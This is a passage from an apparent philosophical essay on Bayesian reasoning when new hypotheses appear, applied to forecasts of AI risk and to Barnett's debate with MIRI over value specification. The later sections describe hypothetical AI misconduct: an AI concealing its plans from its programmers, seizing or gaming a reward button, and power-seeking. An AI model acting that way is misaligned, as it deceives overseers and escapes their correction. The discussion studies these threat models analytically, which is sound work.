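
Adding the language-model path to the list can therefore make AI look safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how dangerous that path is. The rules for awareness growth do not determine this. With the second set of posteriors, the catch-all could add another 0 to 14 points, and she has little basis for choosing a figure.

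### Old evidence

The forecaster gave N a prior of 0.04, but she thought of N only after seeing the evidence. Glymour's other puzzle, the problem of old evidence, is whether such evidence can support N at all. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), a post on the blog Error Statistics, gives the argument in a few lines. If she already knows E, then P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | N) = 1 as well, and Bayes' rule becomes

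P(N | E) = 1 × P(N) / 1 = P(N)

E does not change the probability of N. Yet scientists often treat old evidence as strong support for a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915, and physicists counted the explanation in favour of general relativity.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that when a new theory accounts for an old observation, the evidence for the theory is the discovery that it implies the observation. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence and that a straightforward Bayesian solution already exists. Wenmackers and Romeijn have some sympathy for Garber's idea, but they point out that recent work on it assumes the reasoner already assigns the new theory a probability. This leaves unexplained how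 the theory came to be considered, which is the problem of new theories.

Another approach is a counterfactual prior. The forecaster imagines that she does not know E, asks how probable N would have seemed, and then updates on E. The retroactive priors of open-minded Bayesianism are similar. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede that she can't unlearn the evidence, but they think she can base the prior on objective information, such as how often similar hypotheses have turned out to be true.

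The prior she would have given N is hard to estimate. Without E she might never have formulated N, so there may be no fact about what that prior would have been. Hindsight is also likely to make N seem more obvious than it would have been. Her estimate greatly affects the posterior. With the likelihoods in the table, and assuming that A, B or N is true, a prior of 0.04 for N gives a posterior of 53%, 0.01 gives 22%, and 0.001 gives 3%. If she treated all three hypotheses as equally probable beforehand, as in the restaurant example, the posterior for N would be 93%.

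A catch-all with a definite size would at least rule out the last of these. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) observe in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a new hypothesis can have an equal share only if the catch-all was large enough to supply it. Here the catch-all contained just 0.10. When τ has no value, it is unclear whether there is any limit on the new hypothesis's share.

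For the language-model path, Mahoney's early papers justify a prior above zero, and the wider preference for reinforcement learning suggests that it should not be large. But the historical record is not enough to choose between 0.04 and 0.01. In this example, N ends up more likely than not with a prior of 0.04 but fairly unlikely with a prior of 0.01.

### The universal prior and fitting the data

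Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a prior that does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Hutter is the theorist who funded the text-compression prize. The universal prior of a hypothesis H is

P(H) = 2^(−K(H))

where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program for H. Each extra bit halves the prior, so simple hypotheses start ahead of complicated ones. Every hypothesis that a computer could represent gets some probability, and the total is never more than 1.

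In principle, this removes the problem of new theories, because the complete list already contains every computable hypothesis. A real reasoner considers only a few of them at a time. When she thinks of another, she gives it the prior it would have had from the start and updates on all the evidence, so the result is the same whether she thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence.

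People can't make a new hypothesis more probable just by building into it the data they have already seen, because doing so lengthens its program and lowers its prior. Suppose a coin lands in an irregular sequence of heads and tails over 20 tosses. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives that exact sequence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A rival hypothesis lists the 20 results and gives them a probability of 1. But the rival's program has to contain the list, which makes it about 20 bits longer, so its prior is about a million times smaller, and this cancels out the gain in likelihood.

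Rathmanner and Hutter express this as an inequality. If H accounts for E only by storing it, then K(H) is at least K(E), so H has a tiny prior when the evidence is complicated. Their historical example is Earth-centred astronomy, to which astronomers added epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, until it fitted the observations. A hypothesis has an advantage if it makes the evidence probable with a program much shorter than a list of the evidence.

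The same calculation applies to hypotheses about AI. Someone could now propose that progress was always going to produce a popular chatbot in November 2022. Specifying one month out of 1,024, a period of about 85 years, takes ten bits, which lowers the hypothesis's prior about a thousandfold. This cancels what it gains by predicting the right month, compared with a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly across those months. The simpler hypothesis that general abilities come from predicting text at a large scale avoids this penalty because it doesn't specify a month.

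However, the forecaster can't use the universal prior to check whether 0.04 was right. No general procedure can compute K(H), and its value depends partly on the programming language. No one knows how to write "advanced AI will come from text predictors" as a program that gives probabilities to events, either. For a question like this, the formula is more useful as a reminder to lower a hypothesis's probability for details added after the fact than as a source of numbers.

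### Giving no credit for the past

Some philosophers object that retroactive priors count the evidence twice, since E prompts the reasoner to think of N and then raises N's probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this double counting can do lasting damage. In their example, a fair coin produces the data, and the true hypothesis is already under consideration. Occasionally someone proposes a new, false hypothesis that fits all the past tosses perfectly and predicts that the next toss will probably land a particular way.

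Suppose the catch-all starts at 0.10, each newcomer takes half of what is left, and the other hypotheses assign even odds to each toss between arrivals. Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's formula, the first newcomer needs to fit only six tosses in a row to reach a posterior above two-thirds. The tenth starts with a prior below one in 10,000, but it reaches the same level by fitting the 15 tosses since the previous newcomer. If newcomers keep arriving after long enough intervals, they repeatedly pull the reasoner's forecasts away from 50%, and she never settles on the truth. An ordinary Bayesian whose fixed list included the true hypothesis would settle on it.

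Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to neutralise old evidence by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner herself did. The hypothesis's posterior then equals its prior, and it can gain only from later observations. They prove that, with a limited catch-all, a reasoner who follows this rule converges on the correct probabilities for the next observation once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis.

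In the AI example, this rule would leave N at about 4% instead of 53%, again assuming that A, B or N is true. N would then need about four and a half bits of later evidence to reach even odds against A and B together. That seems too severe for the central idea of the language-model path. Mahoney and others published that idea long before ChatGPT, so it was not fitted to the result and there is no good reason to deny it credit.

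The rule's caution is more appropriate for claims that people added to the idea later, especially claims about danger. The hypothesis "advanced AI will come from text predictors" becomes more specific if we add either "and it will be safe" or "and it will be dangerous". Both versions make the arrival of ChatGPT about equally probable, unless there is some reason why safe or dangerous systems would be more likely to begin as chatbots. Without such a reason, ChatGPT's arrival can raise the probability of both versions but can't favour one over the other.

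## When a new hypothesis should change the old ratios

Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that thinking of a new possibility leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson challenge it with an example in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she told him she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests a possibility he had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now considers an affair much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, and this change in the ratio between two old hypotheses does not seem irrational.

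Suppose he started with odds of 1:50 that they were having an affair rather than just friends. He thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair, but only 0.001 if they were just friends, because he couldn't think of an innocent reason for one. After seeing the visit, his odds were 10:1 in favour of an affair. Once he thinks of the party, he raises the 0.001 to 0.02, and the odds become 1:2. The odds change without any new evidence because his estimate of how probable the visit was between friends depended on which innocent explanations he could think of.

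The food inspector from earlier did not have this problem, because each of her hypotheses about the kitchen implied an exact probability for each test result. The hypothesis "They are just friends" implies no such probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept that fixed ratios may be right in the settings the rule's defenders had in mind, such as a choice among mutually exclusive scientific theories, but they deny that rationality requires fixed ratios in general.

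### Splitting a possibility or adding one

Another of their examples concerns a person deciding whether to go to the cinema. She knows that tonight's film is foreign, and she thinks it will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. That gives her four possibilities. Her awareness can then grow in two ways:

- **Refinement** splits possibilities she already had. She realises that the language may be easy or difficult to follow, so "French thriller" becomes "French thriller in easy language" and "French thriller in difficult language". Her four possibilities become eight more detailed ones.
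- **Expansion** adds possibilities outside the known set. She realises that the film may be a drama. Her four possibilities stay as they were, and she adds "French drama" and "German drama". She had taken thrillers and comedies to be the only options, and she was wrong.

Steele and Stefánsson treat the surprise party as an expansion, and they give a second example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could compare the hypothesis that everyone measures the same speed of light with the hypothesis that the measured speed depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's special theory of relativity, which none of them had considered, changed their relative confidence in the two. This example is less convincing than the party, because physicists came to accept the theory after hearing of it, and their reasons for accepting it, rather than hearing of it, could explain the change.

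Refinement can change the old ratios, even though splitting a possibility brings in nothing from outside. Suppose the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. When she realises that films differ in how difficult their language is, she is therefore 80% confident that this film's language is easy. If she thinks that 70% of the easy films and 30% of the difficult ones are thrillers, her probability for a thriller should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

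One could object that she already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller, so she is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have drawn that conclusion before she became aware of the idea of difficulty, which connects the owner to the genre. They add that a person who discovers a flaw in her earlier beliefs has little reason to preserve the ratios between them.

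A defender could also divide the change into two steps. The reasoner first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps all her ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that she could learn from. Their objection is strong for the filmgoer, who only has a thought, but weaker when a new idea and new evidence arrive together, as they did for many people who first took language models seriously when they used one.

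### The restricted rule

Perhaps the ratios should stay fixed only within the old set of possibilities. On this view, physicists who hear of relativity can change their overall opinion about light, but their opinion on the assumption that Newton's theory is true should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson call this principle Awareness Rigidity. With P for a person's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ for those afterwards, it requires

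P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A)

for every old proposition A, where T\* is roughly the claim that the truth lies within the old set. This works for relativity. It fails for the filmgoer, because after a refinement the old set still covers everything. T\* is then certain, so the principle would require all her old probabilities to stay the same.

The rule that Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, eventually settle on is more modest. The ratio between two old propositions A and B stays the same if two conditions hold:

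1. A and B each satisfy Awareness Rigidity.
2. The new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison. Either they rule out both A and B, or the ratio of A to B, given that one of the new possibilities is true, equals the old ratio.

One of their examples is a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a home. She realises her landlord might sell the flat. This may affect her decision, but it has no bearing on whether the neighbours will be noisy or quiet, so the ratio of those two probabilities should stay the same.

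Steele and Stefánsson say that this is not a substantive rule of rationality, because the conclusion follows from the two conditions by logic alone. It identifies cases in which the ratio will not change, but the reasoner has to judge whether she is in one. Reverse Bayesianism was attractive largely because she could apply it without knowing anything about the subject, and having to make this judgment removes that advantage.

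### The singer and the coin

They added the first condition after Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) identified a problem with an earlier draft of their rule. She compares two cases that start with the same numbers.

In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either the landlord or Bob, and you give each a probability of 0.5. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give "the singer is a tenant" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

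Under the unrestricted rule, every old ratio stays fixed, so "tenant" and "Bob" must remain equally probable. But "tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, which means you must give the other tenant a probability of zero, even after thinking of that possibility.

The draft rule did better. It kept the ratio between the landlord and Bob the same, since neither can be the singer if the other tenant is, and it let the probability of "tenant" rise. You might then give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

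In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. The probability for Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion, because the coin is still fair and heads should stay at 0.5. The same rule would instead keep the ratio between heads and the lion fixed, for example by giving 0.4 to each and 0.2 to Stonehenge, which would raise the probability of tails to 0.6.

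| | First option | Familiar kind | New kind | Whole category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| Singer, after | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 | Tenant 0.6 |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 | Tails 0.5 |

The two cases have the same starting probabilities and logical relations, yet they call for different changes. Mahtani concludes that no restriction stated only in terms of those probabilities and relations will get both right. The coin case fails the revised rule's first condition because the probability of lion, given that the coin lands heads or lion, falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The rule therefore avoids a wrong answer about the coin, but it gives no answer in its place.

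Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in your attitudes to things you have not consciously considered. Suppose you are running the kitchen tap, and the singer shouts at the landlord to fix the water because he and Bob are both tenants. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you are a close friend who has often stayed in what seemed a small, cosy flat for two. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so something other than your conscious thoughts must explain the difference.

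Mahtani's explanation is that you already had dispositions towards the possibility, including how you would have bet on it if asked. Perhaps these amount to a probability you held all along, in which case ordinary Bayesian updating can account for the change if new evidence brought the possibility to mind. She allows that they may instead be some other kind of attitude, and she does not apply her account to radically new concepts. The account is also hard to apply to past beliefs. People can report how surprised they were when ChatGPT appeared, but reconstructing how they would have bet on it ten years earlier is much harder.

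In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by separating the task of working out how a person's set of possibilities has changed from the task of extending her probabilities to the new set. He argues that we need an account of the first task before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism.

### Treating all awareness growth as refinement

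The most direct account of the first task is that the set only ever becomes more finely divided. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this view with the example of a person who has received a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If he learns that poems can be in prose or in verse, he splits "poems". If he learns about short stories, then on de Canson's view he splits "other", the catch-all for everything except novels and poems, even though he seems to be adding something new. He can now tell short stories apart from the rest of that category.

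This requires him to have given "other" some probability from the start. The usual objection is that he doesn't know what the category contains, but De Canson points out that he can still know useful things about it. For example, if the friend who gave him the book loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor poetry.

Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. De Canson describes someone with no training in physics who hears of two candidates for a fundamental theory. This person understands neither candidate any better than "some other theory", but nobody concludes that the two candidates can't have probabilities.

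Steele and Stefánsson worry instead that a person would seem to need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to make sense of "everything else", and she lacks that grasp. They also want a model that fits people who do not realise they are missing anything. De Canson accepts that it is difficult to represent someone who is convinced that every book is a novel or a collection of poems. She attributes this to a more general problem with Bayesian theory, which requires people to recognise every necessary truth.

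The disagreement is smaller for forecasts about AI. Steele and Stefánsson allow people who expect their awareness to grow a more limited catch-all, which covers the possibilities they think they may have left out. Their main example of when people should be open to such possibilities is radical technological change. When scientists first sent information between computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, most people could not foresee that everyone would later carry a computer in their pocket.

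De Canson's argument removes one excuse for leaving "other" blank. A forecaster can defend a figure for it with the same kinds of evidence she uses elsewhere, such as how often earlier lists of possible technologies turned out to be incomplete. The argument also replaces the question of whether an idea was new with the question of which item on her list it came from. But it does not determine which ratios she should keep. The filmgoer's ratio shifted even though her change of mind was a refinement by everyone's definition.

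### When a new idea comes with evidence

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a rule for people who become aware of something and learn a fact about it at the same time. In the paper's example, a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C. He gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, based on their relative frequencies. His doctor then tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that his tests rule out the second, C2.

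The patient can't apply Bayes' rule directly, because he never gave C2 a probability. Under Piermont's rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, the patient first extends his old beliefs to cover the variants and then updates in the usual way:

1. He divides the 1/4 for C between its variants, say 1/8 each. A and B stay at 1/2 and 1/4.
2. He removes C2, which leaves a total of 7/8, and divides everything by that total. A becomes 4/7, B becomes 2/7 and C1 becomes 1/7.

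A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C, up from twice. The news ruled out part of C and no part of A or B. In general, Piermont shows that a ratio can change only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of the two events. He also shows that an event can't become less probable relative to another if the evidence rules out no part of it. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the evidence rules out nothing.

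The rule does not determine how to divide C. If the patient had given C2 three-quarters of C's probability, he would have ended with 8/13 for A, 4/13 for B and 1/13 for C1. He needs medical knowledge to choose between these answers.

Sometimes the evidence concerns a question that divides each of the hypotheses he had considered. Suppose the doctor had told him instead that he carries a gene he had never heard of, and that people with any of the three diseases may or may not carry it. The news rules out part of A, part of B and part of C, but he has no earlier view about how large those parts are. Piermont calls this a "paradigm shift" and proves that his rule then allows almost any new set of probabilities, as long as whatever was impossible stays impossible. The rule therefore gives less guidance the more fundamental the surprise is.

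His rule has the two-step form that Steele and Stefánsson found artificial for the filmgoer. The patient's case fits that form better, because the doctor gives the patient a fact as well as an idea.

### When the prior itself is in doubt

Another economist, Schipper (2025), asks in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* why a reasoner should keep ratios based on a list of hypotheses she now knows to be incomplete. In his model, she assigns a degree of confidence to each of several priors and uses the one she is most confident in. When she becomes aware of something new, she may switch to a different prior.

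Suppose a reasoner is 90% confident in a prior that makes some claim and its negation equally probable, and 10% confident in one that makes the claim twice as probable as its negation. She uses the prior she is most confident in, which is the first. Then she becomes aware of a further question and has to extend each prior to cover it. Keeping the old ratios does not determine how. If she spreads her 90% evenly over ten ways of extending the first prior, each gets 9%. If she sees only one way to extend the second, it keeps its 10% and is now the most probable option. She switches to it, and her odds on the original claim go from 1:1 to 2:1.

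She followed reverse Bayesianism for each prior and for her confidence in the priors, but an observer would think she had broken it. Even if she were 99.9% confident in the first prior, dividing it into a thousand versions would have the same effect.

The result depends on her using only the most probable prior. If she averaged over all the priors, weighted by her confidence in each, her probability for the claim would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper concedes that choosing one gives the model a "non-Bayesian flavor". The example is therefore a weak argument that a careful Bayesian should let her ratios change. It more plausibly describes people who work within one view of a subject until something makes them reconsider it, which may be how many people think about AI. Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to become more useful in economics, where it helps researchers compare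 people who are aware of different things.

### Is a text predictor a kind of machine learning?

Whether the language-model path should change the old ratios depends largely on whether the new hypothesis was a refinement or an expansion. In an example with invented numbers, advanced AI has an 80% chance of coming from machine learning and a 20% chance of being designed by hand under the "learning" worldview. Under the "design" worldview, these probabilities are reversed. A forecaster thinks the two worldviews are equally probable. She then hears of pretrained predictors for the first time and sees that advanced AI has come from them.

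If she treats the pretrained predictor as a refinement of "machine-learned AI" and assigns it a tenth of that category's probability under each worldview, its probability is 8% under the learning worldview and 2% under the design worldview. The likelihood ratio is 4, or two bits, so the probability of the learning worldview rises from 50% to 80%.

Suppose instead she treats it as an expansion, a route that neither worldview had included. She has no reason to think it fits one better than the other, so she gives it the same probability under each, say 5%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the worldviews stay at 50% each.

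| Description of the pretrained predictor | Its probability under the learning worldview | Its probability under the design worldview | Updated odds, learning to design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement of machine-learned AI | 8% | 2% | 4:1 |
| Expansion | 5% | 5% | 1:1 |

This can change her estimate of the danger, even though the events are the same under both descriptions. If the learning worldview puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the design worldview puts it at 50%, and both figures still apply to AI of this kind, her overall estimate falls from 30% to 18% under the first description and stays at 30% under the second.

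Treating text predictors as a refinement of machine learning does not guarantee the learning worldview its advantage, either. People who expected machine learning to succeed often expected reinforcement learning in particular. If the learning worldview gave text predictors a fortieth of its 80% for machine learning, and the design worldview gave them a tenth of its 20%, both would have given the path 2%, and the odds would stay even.

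The choice of description therefore needs its own defence. The meaning of the words favours treating a pretrained predictor as a refinement of machine learning, because anyone working in the field ten years earlier would have called it machine learning. But this doesn't settle the choice, because Stonehenge is a kind of tails and the other tenant is a kind of tenant, yet only one of these new possibilities should raise the probability of its category.

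The two cases seem to differ in what the original probability was based on. The 0.5 for tails came from the coin being fair, which has nothing to do with the engraving, while the 0.5 for "tenant" came entirely from Bob. Similarly, a person may have given machine learning 80% because she thought nobody could write enough rules by hand to produce intelligence. That reason applies to text predictors as well as reinforcement learners, so she can fairly treat the new route as part of what she had already predicted. But if her reason was that reinforcement learning had just mastered Go, her 80% was about reinforcement learning, and text prediction was an additional hypothesis.

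Even if every new hypothesis is a refinement, as de Canson holds, the forecaster still has to decide whether this one refines "machine-learned AI" or "other". If it refines "other", the odds between the two worldviews stay even only if it takes the same amount of probability from "other" under each. If text predictors deserve the same fraction of "other" under both, the odds would shift toward a worldview with 12% in "other" and away from one with 4%.

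What people wrote at the time can sometimes show whether a new hypothesis refines an old one. It is fair to call language models a refinement for Paul Christiano, because his category of prosaic AI already allowed for text predictors. He probably gave them little of that category's probability, since he expected developers to use reinforcement learning. Writers who discussed only designed agents described no such category to split, and few of them recorded how much probability they were keeping for "other".

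## The view that language models count against the older case for doom

The older case for expecting catastrophe, as MIRI and Bostrom developed it, had several parts. An advanced AI would pursue some goal very effectively. People would struggle to specify a goal that covered everything they care about, and to make an AI adopt the goal they had specified. An AI with the wrong goal would then take power from people, because power helps with almost any goal. Some writers think language models have weakened one or more of these parts, and that anyone who found the case convincing should now be less worried.

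The main text for this view is Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which appeared on the forum LessWrong. Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed that goals are easier to specify than MIRI had suggested.

### Understanding, identifying and caring

A cruder argument was already circulating: MIRI thought AI wouldn't understand human values, GPT-4 plainly does, so MIRI was wrong. Barnett rejects it, because he agrees that MIRI never thought this. He separates three problems:

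- Understanding: the AI has to know what people value.
- Value identification: people have to obtain a function that they can use to rate outcomes, with ratings about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.
- Caring: the AI has to aim for the outcomes that the function rates highly.

An AI that understands human values may not give people a usable function, since it might lie about an outcome or refuse to answer. People could also have such a function while the AI pursued something else.

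Barnett's claim is about value identification. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it did what users meant instead of following their words to a disastrous extreme. He expected that people would soon be able to show such a model an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and trust the answer about as much as a person's. He writes that he is "not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value". If he is right, language models weaken the part of the older case that says it is hard to specify a goal.

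Some of his best evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard comes from Arbital. A page there describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the page, having this function "probably solves the whole problem" for a superintelligence, which could work out the facts for itself, but as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for getting one. GPT-4, however, is progress on a rougher version of the problem, because it judges descriptions in words rather than arrangements of matter and offers something like average human opinion rather than true value.

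Both sides can quote the technical agenda that MIRI published in 2017. The agenda says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", which supports Barnett. But it also suggests that an AI might learn values from examples, just as a system can learn to recognise cats in pictures even though nobody can program a rule for doing so. GPT-4 did acquire its judgement by learning, which supports MIRI on this point.

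### The texts Barnett cites

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so you identify her body with a photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it contains less than "an entire human morality".

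In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to people citing the essay as proof that he had expected AI to be bad at understanding human values. He says the example, which isn't about an AI, shows how complex human values are, and therefore how much content people would have to get into an AI's preferences.

The note answers the crude argument but not Barnett's. The Outcome Pump kills your mother because you can't tell it what you want, which is a problem of value identification. People at the time also treated the device as a model of AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, presents the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than "some kind of super-butler", but today's assistants look more like the butler.

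In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable to explain why we should expect alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. After an upgrade, it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers forbid drugs. After another upgrade, it realises that it could alter people's brains to make them smile, and that the programmers would stop it if they knew, so it starts behaving in ways that reassure them.

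Barnett reads this as a fable about a badly specified goal. Rob Bensinger of MIRI points out that the AI talks with its programmers in English and knows what they want. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fable also shows a limit to Barnett's argument. The programmers could already judge outcomes, since they rejected the heroin as soon as they heard about it. A function that matched ordinary human judgement would have rejected it too, but would have been as useless as theirs once the AI began hiding its plans.

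The 2017 talk supports Barnett better. In it, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said that the first difficulty was everything Mickey had left out of the broom's objective. He said the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the AI's choices really depend on the result. These two tasks correspond closely to value identification and caring. Bensinger replies that the example shows how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI can maximise it safely, not that the broom misunderstands the word "fill". But this is also a problem of specifying goals, so his reply does little to answer Barnett.

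MIRI's defenders often respond to optimism about language models with "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of a 2013 essay by Bensinger. Barnett notes that the genie in the essay pursues the goal its programmers wrote too faithfully, and doesn't care that they meant something else. This is nearly the reverse of what the title suggests, which is an AI that ignores the goal people gave it. Bensinger mostly accepts this reading. He wrote the essay before he worked at MIRI, and he now thinks he gave too much credence to the idea that anyone could write such a goal by hand.

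One passage in the essay now supports Barnett's case. Bensinger asks why programmers can't just tell a young AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means. He answers that someone has to turn the instruction into code, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to interpret it. With pretrained predictors, developers now have a system that can interpret the instruction long before they have a superintelligence.

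### How much MIRI's argument depended on language

Bensinger argues that MIRI's argument never depended on AI being bad at language. Even if the Outcome Pump could converse very well, someone would still have to get the right content into its goals. But he concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general.

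Barnett suspects that specifying goals looked so difficult partly because MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it became generally intelligent, too late to use that ability for alignment. As evidence he cites a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." An argument can grant that a superintelligence will understand English and still depend on when AI first understands it, because the timing determines which methods people can use.

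Another reply is that a function of this kind isn't much use, because people could always ask each other whether an outcome was good. A program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers would be very short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answer that a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model built into the system could check every decision with access to the relevant information.

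That would be an improvement, but a powerful AI trained to get high ratings might look for outcomes that the model rates highly by mistake. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a person gives the ratings by pressing a button, the AI may do best by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett is more hopeful, because checking a plan is usually easier than producing it, and because people can use tools without goals of their own to help with the checking. The dispute has moved from whether people can identify good outcomes to whether their judgements would remain reliable against an AI that had reason to exploit the errors in them.

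Some readers of the exchange think the two sides mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky has often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an ideal he calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report ordinary opinion, but working out the ideal might take moral discoveries as difficult as new science. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky treated the ideal as an aspiration and had a far lower standard for avoiding extinction, which was an AI that doesn't kill everyone. This reply is good for an AI with a limited job, such as curing cancer without harming the patients. It is less convincing for an AI that people leave in charge of the world indefinitely, because small errors in ordinary judgement could add up.

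Another objection is mathematical. If training favours goals with short descriptions, just as the universal prior favours hypotheses with short programs, and human values take a million bits to write out, an AI would almost never acquire those values by luck. Barnett's function seems to remove this obstacle, because "whatever this model rates highly" is a short description.

But a good model of the world shortens the descriptions of other goals too. Suppose that, given such a model, it takes 100 bits to point to human values and 90 bits to point to "whatever earns a high score in training". The second goal is still about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as probable as the first. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that training favors shorter descriptions in this way. If it does, the result depends on the relative lengths of the two descriptions, which we can't infer from GPT-4's good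 answers. Barnett can accept this objection because it concerns which goal the AI ends up with.

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), by an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, makes the more ambitious argument that the process by which people form their values "is not that complex", and that developers might guide a similar process in an AI. If so, complexity would be less of an obstacle both to specifying what an AI should care about and to making it care.

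The more likely someone thinks other failures are, the less Barnett's argument should lower their estimate of the danger. Suppose a forecaster expects catastrophe if people specify the wrong goal or if the AI fails to adopt the right one. She treats these as independent and gives each a probability of 50%, so her overall risk is 75%. If she lowers the probability of specifying the wrong goal to 10% because of GPT-4, her overall risk falls to 55%. A second forecaster agrees with her about specification but thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI won't adopt the right goal. The same change lowers his overall risk from 95% to 91%.

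Soares resembles the second forecaster. In a remark that Barnett quotes, he says "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than choosing the target. Someone with that view can accept Barnett's argument in full and remain almost as worried as before.

### The argument from origins

About a year later, Barnett restated his argument, focusing less on MIRI and more on the picture of AI that people on LessWrong shared around 2015. They commonly expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue to a disastrous extreme. Language models, by contrast, usually follow instructions as people intend them.

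According to the argument from origins, concern about AI developed when a goal-maximiser was almost the only detailed model of general intelligence anyone had. Even when Bostrom discussed software that only searches for a solution to a programming problem, he assumed someone would have to give it a formal criterion of success. He worried that it would satisfy the criterion in some unintended way, or remove whatever interfered with its search. A programmer can now describe the desired code in ordinary language. If people came to fear AI because they could imagine only one kind, their fear is weaker evidence that other kinds are dangerous.

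The argument is better understood as a claim that the older case left out hypotheses, since the origin of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A writer who could imagine only maximisers may have overestimated the risk from general AI, much as the man who hadn't thought of a surprise party was too sure of an affair. Learning of another kind of AI gives that writer a reason to reconsider the estimate, though not necessarily to lower it.

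If sound, this argument weakens the assumption that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal, and any conclusions that depend on that assumption. It has more force against people who took their confidence from the literature on maximisers without considering alternatives than against people who had considered them. In 2013, a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* thought that the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with the sort of system people would build if they were thinking about safety from the beginning. This participant expected something messier than a designed maximiser and did not find it reassuring. Christiano's prosaic AI is another alternative to the designed maximiser.

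*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) supports a similar conclusion with a philosophical argument that doesn't rely on language models. Thorstad examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. The older case needs a strong version of this claim, since an AI could find some power useful without trying to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. If he is right, the older case was already too weak before language models appeared, and would have been just as weak if AI had arrived as a designed maximiser.

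### Alignment as the likely default

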